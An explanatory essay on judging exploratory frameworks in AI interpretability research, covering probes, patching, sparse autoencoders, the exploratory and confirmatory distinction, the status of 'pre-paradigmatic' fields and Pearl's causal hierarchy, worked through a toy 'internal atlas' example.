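# How to assess exploratory frameworks in AI interpretability

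## What an exploratory framework is and what it claims

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. People design how a network learns without specifying what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), which is why the field exists. A trained network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers, so anyone who wants to describe it has to start by proposing what its parts are.

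An exploratory framework is a set of concepts for describing a system, proposed before evidence has settled its central claims. One example is superposition, the hypothesis that neural networks represent more properties than they have dimensions. A newer example is the claim, made in July 2026, that language models have a global workspace, which is roughly a shared store of information that many internal processes can draw on.

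### From text to activations

When a language model is given the words "The capital of France is", the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, the software replaces the five tokens with five lists of numbers, each typically thousands long, and passes them through a stack of layers. These internal numbers are the model's activations.

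In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds something to each list. Attention modules move information between positions, so the list at "is" can carry information about "France" and "capital". Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, and researchers have often linked them to recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should be among the most probable.

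The running total at each position is the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting list, and a and m are what attention and the MLP add at each layer, then after three layers

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃),

leaving aside a rescaling step. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions in it.

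### Features, probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network is said to represent, often as a direction in its activations. For example, a feature might be "this text is about France". If the network does represent that feature as a direction, how far an activation extends along the direction shows how strongly the feature is present.

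Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things called features, each with its own assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the internal component that represents a property from the property itself, since the two senses are easily confused. Here "feature" means the property.

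A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from activations. In the toy example, a researcher would collect the activations at the final word of many prompts about France, Italy, Japan and other countries, and train a classifier to name the country. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the country is decodable, but this does not show that the model uses it. A probe might also recover the number of letters in "France", even though the answer "Paris" presumably does not depend on that number. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

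To find out about use, researchers intervene: they change activations deliberately and watch the output. Ablation removes something. If w is the direction for France, the standard recipe subtracts from the activation h the part that lies along w:

h − (h·w / w·w) w.

In a two-number example, the activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction is w = (1, 1). The part of h along w is (3.5, 3.5). Subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and a measurement along w now gives zero. If "Paris" then becomes much less likely, the removed part mattered. If "Paris" stays likely, that doesn't show that the removed part was irrelevant, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

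Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", copies the part of the activation that encodes the country, puts it into a run on "The capital of France is" and checks whether the answer becomes "Rome". Steering adds a direction, such as the one for Italy, to the activation without removing anything first.

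Probing for a country requires a researcher who already has countries in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need the list of concepts beforehand. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training keeps down the sum

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the dictionary and z says how much of each item to use. The first term is the error of the rewriting. The second charges for using items at all, and λ sets the price, so most entries of z end up at zero. The activation at "is" might come out as 0.9 of item 4,112 plus 0.6 of item 873. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate item 4,112 most strongly, finds France in nearly all of them and writes "France" beside it. That label is an interpretation, and training did not produce it. Some researchers call the dictionary items "latents"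 for this reason, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain: "feature" already has too many meanings.

### Frameworks, methods, results and theorems

The linear representation hypothesis is a convenient example of a framework. It holds that networks represent concepts as directions, that adding those directions combines the concepts, and that the strength of a concept corresponds to length along its direction. Barez and colleagues count it among four core hypotheses of the field, which shape researchers' methods and experiments even though none has been rigorously proven.

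Because frameworks influence methods, it is easy to confuse the two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method, and running it produces a dictionary whether or not the ideas behind it are right. Researchers took up SAEs largely because of the superposition hypothesis. But dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. A disappointing dictionary might only mean that the SAE was badly trained.

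A framework claims more than a measured result does. Suppose that patching the country part of the activation changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" in 93 of 100 prompts. That count is the same however anyone describes the experiment. A framework adds an account of what kind of thing the experimenter changed, and it implies something about prompts and models that nobody has tried yet.

Some claims in a framework are theorems. The sum for h₃ above, for example, follows from the transformer architecture, so no experiment on a trained model could overturn it. The idea that each term in the sum does one intelligible job does not follow from the architecture and may well be false, though it can look just as mathematical in a paper. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that formal proofs in machine learning give certainty about abstract objects, but often need strongly simplifying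 assumptions and so are often poorly suited to explaining complicated real systems. A theorem about networks whose features are all linear applies to a real network only to the extent that its features are linear.

### One sentence, read three ways

Frameworks are written in ordinary prose, which is ambiguous. For example, a paper might contain the sentence "The model looks France up in an internal atlas."

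The statement that a model has an "internal atlas" could be a definition. The researchers may have decided to use the term for any set of activations from which a probe can read a country's capital. If the probe works, the model has an atlas by definition. Someone may find the definition unhelpful, but they can't refute it. If the researchers also state which probe, layer and accuracy they require, they have an operational definition, which specifies the measurement used to decide whether the concept applies.

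It could mean, as a hypothesis, that the model keeps facts about countries in one shared store and uses that store to answer questions about capitals, currencies and languages. This could be wrong, because the model might use separate mechanisms for capitals and currencies. In that case, changing the information about France that the model uses for one question would not change its answer to the other.

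It could also be a metaphor that likens the model's handling of geography to a person turning to the right page. Metaphors suggest experiments and help readers remember ideas. They can be apt or misleading, but measurements don't establish that they are true.

A problem arises when a paper supports the sentence on one reading and draws conclusions from it on another. A successful probe establishes the atlas as defined. If the discussion section then describes a model that "consults its atlas", it assumes the hypothesis, which the probe did not test. This shift in meaning can be unintentional. Herrmann and colleagues regard unclear concepts and missing operational definitions as a general weakness of empirical machine learning. One of their examples is clustering. Some researchers treat clusters as peaks in a mixture of distributions, others as connected pieces of a dataset, and it is unclear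 whether the two ideas pick out the same real-world things.

### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory research looks for patterns, concepts or hypotheses without specifying them in advance, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis chosen before examining the data. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) add in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that a confirmatory test should at least use different data from those that suggested the hypothesis. Confirmatory researchers also settle the design and analysis beforehand, deliberately giving up the freedom that makes exploration productive.

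With the toy prompt, exploration might mean browsing a few hundred activations and noticing a direction that seems to track France. Confirmation would mean writing down a prediction, for instance that adding this direction to unseen prompts about Italy will produce "Paris" at least 80 times in 100, before running them. One paper could include both, so Lange and colleagues apply the two words to pieces of research rather than to whole studies. They also warn about researchers who find a pattern first and then report it as though they had predicted it, sometimes without noticing. This leaves readers more confident than the evidence warrants.

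Herrmann and colleagues think that most empirical machine learning research is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. They also consider a sharp division between the two an oversimplification and prefer a continuum. In their view, even a carefully planned comparison is not fully confirmatory, because it is rarely clear what wider population the chosen datasets represent.

A framework is exploratory when its central claims are still unsettled. Not every experiment done within it has to be exploratory, and some of its narrower predictions may already have passed strict tests.

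### Pursuing and accepting

The epistemic status of a claim is how well it is supported and by what kind of evidence. The kind of evidence matters because support from probes in ten models differs from support from interventions in one model in kind, not only in amount.

Epistemic status bears on acceptance, which means judging an idea true or well supported, whereas pursuit means judging it worth working on. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who introduced it in 1977 to explain how scientists can reasonably take up new theories that have less support than the old ones. Pursuing an idea includes stating it precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them. By Peter Achinstein's definition, which Duerr and Fischer (2025) adopt as a starting point in *Rationally warranted promise*, it does not include believing the idea or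 even thinking it probable.

Whether a theory is worth pursuing is a separate question from whether it is acceptable. Marshall and Warren's early theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was well worth pursuing before it was acceptable, when much research favoured stomach acid as the cause. In the other direction, Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants solved a long-standing problem but ended a research programme. Fischer uses both cases, and quotes the philosopher Ernan McMullin to the effect that we can infer nothing about a theory's epistemic status from its potential for further research.

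Deciding whether to pursue a theory requires different criteria from deciding whether to accept it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that if pursuit only required meeting the criteria for acceptance to a lower standard, scientists would always pursue the best-established theory, since it scores highest on those criteria, and much of actual science would make no sense. The two decisions are still connected, because early empirical success is a good reason to keep pursuing a theory, as Duerr and Fischer acknowledge.

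### Four ways of being unresolved

Papers and reviews often describe a claim as "not yet resolved". The phrase covers situations that have little in common.

Some claims are untested. For example, nobody has checked whether patching the country changes the model's answer about currency as well as its answer about the capital, though someone could run the experiment. Until someone does, there is no direct evidence for or against the claim, and its long survival in the literature doesn't add any.

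Others have been tested, with mixed results. According to the privileged access hypothesis, a model interpreting itself can reach internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. When experimenters inserted representations of concepts into models' activations, the models sometimes detected them. But a study that Barez and colleagues cite found that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict that of other models. For the linear representation hypothesis, evidence from probes and steering supports the weak version, that some concepts are represented linearly, but Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, that all concepts are, is false for some models. Calling either hypothesis "unresolved" is fair only if one also reports these results.

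A third group of claims cannot be tested at present because researchers lack an instrument, access or a definition. One example is the claim that a certain model represents more than a million features. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so two careful teams could count the features in the same network and reach different totals without either making a mistake. An agreed definition might make the claim testable. Access to a commercial model's internals might do the same for claims about models that outsiders can currently study only through their answers.

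Finally, some claims are untestable in principle. Suppose the atlas's defenders say that it leaves no trace in any activation and makes no difference to any output. No observation could count against that, even with better tools, so the defenders would have to change the claim to make it testable. In practice, it can be hard to tell such a claim from one that can't be tested with current instruments, particularly when its defenders haven't said what instrument would be needed.

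### What an assessor has to deliver

Assessing a framework means judging the epistemic status of each of its claims separately, and judging whether further work is worthwhile. A single verdict on the framework would hide how much its claims differ in status. Judging further work worthwhile means that it would serve the field's interests, and does not imply that any particular person should do it. Fischer points out that someone can consider climate research highly worth pursuing while lacking the skills to contribute to it.

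Suppose a team proposes the internal atlas and reports a working probe along with the patching result above. A short assessment might run like this:

- The country is decodable from the activation at the last word: well supported, for prompts of this form.
- The model uses that information to produce the capital: supported by intervention, in one model.
- One store serves capitals, currencies and languages: untested.
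- "Atlas", taken as a picture of how the model works: a metaphor, with no epistemic status to assign.
- Further work: worthwhile, because patching the country in prompts about currency would bear directly on the idea of a shared store, and the team already has the tools.

Another assessor might think the currency experiment a poor use of a month and still agree with every other line.

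## Deciding which standard the work should meet

An assessor has to work out what the researchers were trying to do before asking whether they did it well. The paper on the internal atlas fails as a test of the shared store, because nothing in it bears on the store, but it might be quite good as a first look that gives other people something to test.

Reviewers who expect every early proposal to include a finished test will reject most new concepts before anyone has worked out what follows from them. But expecting too little will let guesses circulate as findings.

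### Exploratory work reported as confirmation

Herrmann and colleagues describe a typical machine learning paper as one that introduces a new method and reports experiments in which it beats older ones, often with a significance test. The researchers have usually tried several versions of the method before running that test, and this trial and error largely invalidates it, even though the experiments look like a test of the hypothesis that the new method is better.

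A made-up case shows why. Suppose a team tries 20 directions in a network's activations, none of which has any real effect, and uses a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a team tries several directions and reports only the one that "worked", readers can't distinguish its paper from one by a team that tried a single direction and got it right.

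This can happen without anyone cheating. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere, depending on the datasets, the performance measures and how these were combined.

Lange and colleagues checked whether published articles distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. They surveyed 115 articles from 2023 in two biostatistics journals, all of which studied statistical methods by running them on real or simulated data. None of the articles labelled any part of their research exploratory or confirmatory, and only one contained explicit hypotheses. Of the 115 articles, 106 evaluated at least one method that they also proposed. Authors often described their results as "as expected", which suggests that they had hypotheses but hadn't written them down.

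Lange and colleagues think a first evaluation by a method's inventors can rarely count as confirmatory. The inventors have no earlier evidence to plan a proper test from. They know their own method better than competing ones and would presumably like it to win. They may also have developed it on the datasets they later use to evaluate it. Lange and colleagues call such results "pseudo-confirmatory" when researchers present them as confirmatory.

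Neither paper is about interpretability, and they aren't independent evidence, since three people worked on both. Herrmann and colleagues wrote a position paper and did no survey of their own, and Lange and colleagues counted only biostatistics articles. Still, the reasons for caution seem to apply to a new interpretability framework about as well as to a new statistical method, because the people who introduce the concept usually also choose the model, the prompts and the first experiments.

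Herrmann and colleagues want researchers to do more exploration and more confirmation, and to say openly which they are doing. They separate exploration that develops a method from exploration that aims at insight into a problem or phenomenon, and think that machine learning undervalues the second kind. Reviewers' demands are part of the problem. Herrmann and colleagues quote Nakkiran and Belkin, who report that reviewers often want improved applications, or a "theoretical justification" for purely experimental papers. This gives researchers who have simply found something interesting a reason to present it as something else.

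For confirmatory work, they ask for replications and neutral comparisons. In a neutral comparison, people compare existing methods that they know about equally well, following a plan fixed in advance. For the atlas, that might mean having a second team with no stake in the idea test it against the alternative that separate mechanisms handle capitals and currencies.

### Objections to the two labels

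Some critics think the distinction between exploration and confirmation directs attention to the wrong problem. Many published results in psychology have failed to replicate, and Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, blame an abundance of flexible theories rather than a failure to keep the two apart. They argue that good theories are hard to vary, meaning that they explain what they are supposed to explain, fit with other good theories and can't easily be adapted to explain whatever is found. They would rather see more criticism of theories by argument than more rules about method.

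The atlas shows what they are worried about. Its defenders could register in advance the prediction that changing the model's information about France will change its answers about both capitals and currencies. If only the capitals change, they could reply that the atlas keeps currencies on a separate page. The registration would be in perfect order and nobody would have learned much about the atlas. (This is close to Karl Popper's demand that a theory be falsifiable.)

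A second objection is that the word "exploratory" excuses too much. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) criticize an influential 2012 paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues, which they read as accepting invalid statistics and selective reporting as long as researchers label the result exploratory. They see no reason to expect misused statistics to lead reliably to discoveries, and they point out that nobody would send a team to explore the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment.

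The labels "exploratory" and "confirmatory" are also hard to apply. Lange and colleagues place one study from their own circle, a comparison of methods for predicting cancer survival, somewhere between exploration and strict confirmation. The researchers fixed much of the design beforehand, including the datasets and the methods, but still had to make some choices as they went along. A later study showed that such choices could change the results considerably. The type of analysis doesn't determine the label either, because researchers can use a significance test in an exploratory study and a simple graph in a confirmatory one.

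These are good objections to treating the labels as grades of quality, but readers still need to know whether the data that suggested a hypothesis also served to test it. They need that information about the 20 directions however good the theory is. Szollosi and Donkin are right that it isn't enough. A framework that fits every outcome gains no support from a test on new data, so an assessor has to examine the theory as well as the history of the experiments.

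### What careful exploration looks like

The historian and philosopher of science Friedrich Steinle gave exploration a more demanding meaning in 1997. As Feest and Devezer explain, he used "exploratory experimentation" for the systematic variation of experimental conditions, often when scientists have no theory of the subject and their concepts are still unsettled. Exploration in this sense produces new data instead of only re-examining existing data.

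Applied to the toy network, this would mean varying the prompt's wording, its language, the position of the word "France", the layer and the model, one at a time, and recording whether the direction that seems to track France still responds. Suppose it responds to "The capital of France is" and just as strongly to "Unlike France, Italy has its capital at". The researcher had assumed that the direction encodes the country the question is about, but it now looks more like it encodes any country the text mentions. No hypothesis has passed a test, but the researcher now has two better concepts in place of one, because they can distinguish being mentioned from being the subject of the question.

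Feest and Devezer conclude that exploration should be planned and thorough, and that researchers should state their assumptions. Their position requires the researcher in the example to say why they started with countries and which conditions they varied, but not to have a finished theory. The researcher should also report the variations that made no difference. The statistician John Tukey, whose work on exploratory data analysis Feest and Devezer prefer to the 2012 account, likewise thought that explorers should describe more than chance surprises, because ordinary recurring patterns and negative results could matter too.

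### When a doubtful framework is worth testing

Careful exploration takes time, and most new frameworks are probably wrong, but some may still be worth pursuing. In what Laudan called the context of acceptance, scientists ask which approach has solved the most problems so far. In the context of pursuit, he thought it could be rational to work on a younger approach that had solved fewer problems but was making faster progress.

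A brand-new framework may not have solved anything yet, which makes its rate of progress hard to judge. A rough estimate of costs and benefits can stand in for it. Suppose the atlas team gives the shared store a 10% chance of being real. If it is real and they know it, they can build one set of tools for capitals, currencies and languages instead of three, which would save 60 researcher-weeks. A decisive test would take 2 researcher-weeks. The expected saving is

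0.10 × 60 = 6 researcher-weeks,

so the test is worth running, with an average net gain of 4 weeks. It would still break even if the team's credence, or degree of belief, were only 2/60, about 3.3%.

The word "decisive" carries much of this result. Suppose instead that the test comes out positive for 80% of real stores and for 20% of imaginary ones, and that building the shared tools after a false positive wastes 20 weeks. The chance of a true positive is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the chance of a false positive is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. If the team acts on positive results, the expected net value is

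0.08 × 60 − 0.18 × 20 − 2 = −0.8 researcher-weeks.

The same framework with the same credence is no longer worth testing this way, because even after a positive result, the probability of a shared store would be only 0.08/0.26, or about 31%.

The other inputs matter too. A 10% credence in an untested idea is a rough guess, and at 1% the expected saving falls to 0.6 weeks, less than the two weeks that even a decisive test would take. The test saves 60 weeks only if the team wouldn't have discovered the shared store anyway, say in the first week of building the tools. The comparison also leaves out what else the team could do. If another experiment would take the same two weeks and save nine on average, they should run that one first.

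The calculation gives no reason to believe that the shared store exists. The 10% credence was an input, and the team has no grounds for raising it until the test is done. If the possible saving were 600 weeks, the expected saving would be 60 weeks and the test would be well worth running, but the chance that the store exists would still be 10%. The calculation also justifies only two weeks of work. A longer programme would need its own estimate, preferably made after the first result.

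### Kuhn and the argument from immaturity

Supporters of a framework with weak evidence can also argue that it is too early to ask for firm evidence, because interpretability as a whole is young and "pre-paradigmatic".

The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) describes a paradigm as a set of concepts, theories and methods, together with standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution to a field. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers agree on no particular theory or body of facts. Once they settle on one, they use it to solve puzzles, a phase Kuhn called normal science. Results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate until there is a crisis, in which researchers start to debate basic assumptions. Eventually most of them may move to a new paradigm. The argument from immaturity is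 tempting because a paradigm includes standards, so a field without one seems to have no agreed standards to apply.

One early interpretability essay shows how researchers can be speculative without asking for leniency. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
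- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

"Zoom In" called its claims "deliberately speculative". It argued that a strong version of an idea can be worth stating even if it might be false, and compared its claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, introduced the series it belonged to as "early stage exploratory research".

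"Zoom In" offers a good deal of evidence for its narrower claims, such as the claim that certain neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detect curves. Images that the researchers generated to activate these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started.

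Olah and colleagues made three further arguments based on the connections between neurons. First, they could read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons. Second, later neurons used the output to detect shapes like circles and spirals. Third, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how the original worked, and the replacement behaved much like it. Building a circuit this way tests the account, because a circuit built from a badly wrong account would probably have behaved differently. Even so, they did not rule out that some rare stimulus other than a curve also activates the neurons.

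A forum post recommending *Zoom In* praised its claims as concrete and testable. That description fits "these neurons detect curves" better than "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", which was meant partly as advice about how to study networks. Strong evidence about curve detectors only modestly supports the broad claim. The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *Zoom In* acknowledges that such neurons are a major challenge for its approach.

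### Does the field already have a paradigm?

Sharkey thinks that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the computations inside networks in detail, was never pre-paradigmatic. In his view, it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. That paradigm includes the idea that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. Researchers who look for the inputs that activate an artificial neuron most strongly are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in brains in 1959. Ablation corresponds to experiments that cool or burn parts of a brain. The field also inherited standards for what counts as a contribution, such as finding a neuron that responds to a particular person. Researchers found one for Jennifer Aniston in a human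 brain in 2005 and one for Donald Trump in an artificial network in 2021, and both findings counted as contributions.

A field can have a paradigm without having a good one. Sharkey thinks computational neuroscience has made rather little progress, and that the current wave of interpretability, which relies on sparse dictionaries, entered a crisis around 2025. He lists the missing definition of a feature among the unsolved problems. He also concedes that whether the field has a paradigm is partly subjective. Someone who sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning, rather than of neuroscience, could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

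The opposing view is that the field lacks good paradigms. One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who had argued this in an earlier post, suggested that wording instead of "pre-paradigmatic". The linear representation hypothesis illustrates the complaint. If a researcher looks for a linear representation of some property and doesn't find one, the dataset may be poor, the model may never have learned the property, or the hypothesis may be false for that property. The hypothesis offers little help in telling these apart, so it tends to explain successes afterwards better than it predicts them. The algebra of the residual stream is much better established, but it doesn't explain what each operation is for.

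The two sides seem to disagree little about the state of the field. Both think that researchers work with a recognisable set of ideas and that those ideas aren't good enough. Adam Shai, another commenter, suspected that most people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mean only that there is no good paradigm yet, and asked how the answer would affect what researchers should do. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question was "very action-relevant". The commenter TsviBT still wanted a word for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter.

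In reply to Sharkey, one commenter with a background in neuroscience found several of his parallels superficial, since turning something up or down to see what happens is a basic experiment in nearly every science. Another asked why the field mostly ignores work on explainable machine learning and causal discovery, where researchers had already discussed many of the same problems. Both comments weaken Sharkey's account of where the paradigm came from. They also weaken the excuse that the field is immature, because a young field can borrow standards of evidence from older, related fields. Olah and colleagues did so when they argued that their evidence for curve detectors seemed to meet the standards of neuroscience.

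### What immaturity changes

The state of a field affects what is worth publishing. According to Sharkey, until about 2021 parts of the deep learning community doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so documenting some was a legitimate contribution. The same demonstration would add much less now. When nobody has a concept that works, a paper that proposes a concept and shows how to test it can deserve publication even if it doesn't confirm anything.

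Even if exploratory work is held to a lower standard in other ways, it should be reported just as honestly. In a mature science, readers can be suspicious of a surprising result because it conflicts with a well-tested theory. In interpretability they often have only the researchers' account of what they did, so omissions in that account do more damage.

A field's immaturity is a reason to be less confident in its results, although some people cite it to defend exploratory work. Herrmann and colleagues quote the psychologists Fife and Rodgers, who hold that a science's maturity "puts a cap on the exploratory/confirmatory continuum", and suggest that something similar is true of machine learning. Researchers may not yet be able to run strict confirmatory tests, perhaps because they can't say which population of models their results apply to, and without those tests readers have less reason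 to believe the results.

The excuse also has limits. Lange and colleagues point out that medicine sometimes lacks a strong theory of why a treatment works, yet its large phase III trials are prime examples of confirmatory research. Medical researchers can run these trials because they have done smaller studies first. Herrmann and colleagues mention a similar scheme of four phases for new statistical methods. Researchers begin with an idea and some reasoning in its favour, test it in a narrow setting, then in a wider range of settings, and finally learn when the method fails and when to prefer it. An interpretability framework tested in one model would be in the second phase, which is a problem only if its authors write as though it had reached the fourth.

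### A decision rule

The sensible default is one that Lange and colleagues take from a paper on preclinical research: treat all work as exploratory unless the researchers explicitly say that it is confirmatory. Exploratory work then owes its readers:

- concepts clear enough for another team to apply them to a new case;
- a full account of the search, including what the researchers tried and dropped and how they chose their examples;
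- at least one test that somebody could run next.

Once the researchers claim to have confirmed something, they also owe:

- a hypothesis and an analysis plan that they fixed beforehand, ideally in a public registry;
- data other than those that suggested the hypothesis;
- enough cases, and a statement of which models and inputs the conclusion covers;
- some protection against their own preferences, such as analysts who don't know which result would favour the framework.

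Under this rule, the atlas team can publish the shared store as a hypothesis without registering anything. They must say what would count as a shared store and report how many layers and directions they tried before patching changed the answer in 93 of 100 prompts. They can also name the currency experiment as the next test. If they claim in the abstract to have confirmed a shared store, the second list applies, and they meet none of its requirements.

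## Splitting the framework into claims and matching each to its evidence

The atlas paper may owe its readers a registered test for one claim and only a clear concept for another, so an assessor has to know which claims it makes. Papers rarely list them. Suppose the abstract reads:

> Language models use an internal atlas. Our Atlas Finder locates this atlas, which controls the models' answers about capitals. The atlas is like a traveller's mental map and gives developers a single place to correct outdated facts.

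An assessor can take this apart in four steps:

1. List every assertion, including those in the title, the captions and the names of methods.
2. Rewrite each one without its suggestive name, using only inputs, activations and outputs where possible.
3. Mark its type: something exists, a method finds it, it causes behaviour, it holds across models, it resembles something familiar, or it is useful.
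4. Write beside it the strongest evidence that the researchers offer, or "none".

For the atlas, the result might look like this:

| Claim without the name | Type | Strongest evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word carry the country in the prompt | Exists | A probe names the country on new prompts |
| One set of activations serves questions about capitals, currencies and languages | Exists | None |
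| The probe reads the country and not something that merely accompanies it | A method finds it | Accuracy on new prompts |
| Changing that part of the activation changes the capital the model gives | Causes behaviour | Patching changed the answer in 93 of 100 prompts |
| The same holds in other language models | Holds across models | None |
| Countries that are close on a map have similar activations | Resembles something familiar | None |
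| Developers can correct one fact this way without spoiling others | Useful | None |

The three sentences contain seven claims. The claim about other models comes from the plural "language models" in the abstract, but the team studied only one model.

Rewriting the claims takes the most judgment. The phrase "like a traveller's mental map" has no obvious testable meaning, so the row about neighbouring countries is only a guess at what the team meant. If they reject it, they can name another property of maps they had in mind or accept that the phrase is a metaphor. A rewritten claim is probably clear enough if someone who has never heard of the atlas could propose an experiment to test it.

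The patching result is the best evidence in the paper, but it belongs in one row because the team patched only prompts about capitals, in one model, and didn't check whether other facts survived. Different types of claim also need different evidence, since a tool can correct facts even if its inventors are wrong about why it works, and a real mechanism may have no practical use.

Researchers already assess papers in roughly this way. Neel Nanda, for example, divided the global workspace paper of July 2026 into four parts.

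### Suggestive names and speculation

The second step guards against mixing speculation with technical claims. Drew McDermott criticized his AI colleagues for this in 1976, and also for using suggestive definitions. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made the same two complaints about machine learning, among others.

A suggestive definition names a technical concept with a word that already has an everyday meaning, which brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear", and model components called "thought vectors". Once such a term catches on, later writers confuse readers whether they use it or replace it. A name can also hide a lack of progress. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but by 2018 researchers used the phrase to mean making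 accurate predictions on particular datasets.

Their main example of speculation presented as explanation is batch normalization, a technique that makes networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it in 2015 attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training. The paper never specified how to measure those changes, so it was hard to tell whether the explanation was true, and some later work suggested that it was wrong. Meanwhile, another paper had repeated the explanation as "well-known". The technique's success presumably made the explanation easier to believe.

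Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to ban speculation or colourful names. They praised the paper on dropout, another training technique, for confining a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section labelled "Motivation". They also admitted that high standards might keep unusual ideas out of print, and said they would rather researchers broke the rules than left an idea unshared. They wrote their essay for a workshop debate, took some of the examples from their own papers, and didn't count how common the habits were. They labelled their claim that the habits were becoming more common as speculation.

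They suggest that writers ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work. The atlas team, for example, might ask whether they would bet on the currency experiment.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

After listing the claims and the evidence, the assessor has to decide whether they match. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which sorts causal questions into three levels. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. The paper's running example is a model that refuses some harmful requests. Here, y denotes whether the model refuses, and h denotes its activation at some layer.

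**Association** is about what goes together. Activation and refusal are associated if

p(y | h) ≠ p(y),

which means that knowing h changes how likely refusal seems. A successful probe shows this, which supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, say, and separately influence both h and the refusal.

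**Intervention** is about what happens when someone changes something. The comparison is now between p(y) and

p(y | do(h := h′)),

where "do" indicates that the researcher set the activation to h′ instead of waiting for that value to occur. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts normally and 85 of them after the change. This supports the claim that the change affects refusal on prompts like these. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

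**Counterfactual** questions concern a single case. If the model complied with a prompt x₀, would it have refused had h been h′? The rise from 20 to 85 refusals doesn't settle this, because the model still complied with 15 prompts and x₀ may be one of them.

This third level looks easier to reach in a network than in medicine, where nobody can give one patient two different treatments at once. With a network's randomness switched off, a researcher can run x₀ again with only h changed and observe the output. Joshi and colleagues object that this is only the middle step of Pearl's three-step procedure. The first step infers from the original run whatever else determined the output, and the last works out the new output while holding those other factors fixed. Ordinary patching doesn't include a causal model that specifies those factors.

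Their requirement seems too strong for one fully specified change to a deterministic program, since everything else that went into the run is known. It makes more sense when the claim is about a concept. To find out what the model would have done if it "hadn't recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must decide which activations count as recognising harm and which others to leave unchanged. Two researchers could decide differently and get different answers.

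### Three gaps between claim and evidence

Joshi and colleagues list seven common gaps between what interpretability papers imply and what their evidence supports. One is assuming that a model uses information because it can be decoded from the model. Three others affect claims already backed by interventions.

Evidence that an explanation exists does not show that it is the only one, but the word "the" often implies that it is. A researcher who finds a group of components that produces a behaviour may call it "the circuit" for that behaviour. The experiment shows only that this circuit can produce the behaviour, and other circuits in the same network might also produce it. The question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation is called identifiability, and more interventions of the same kind may not answer it.

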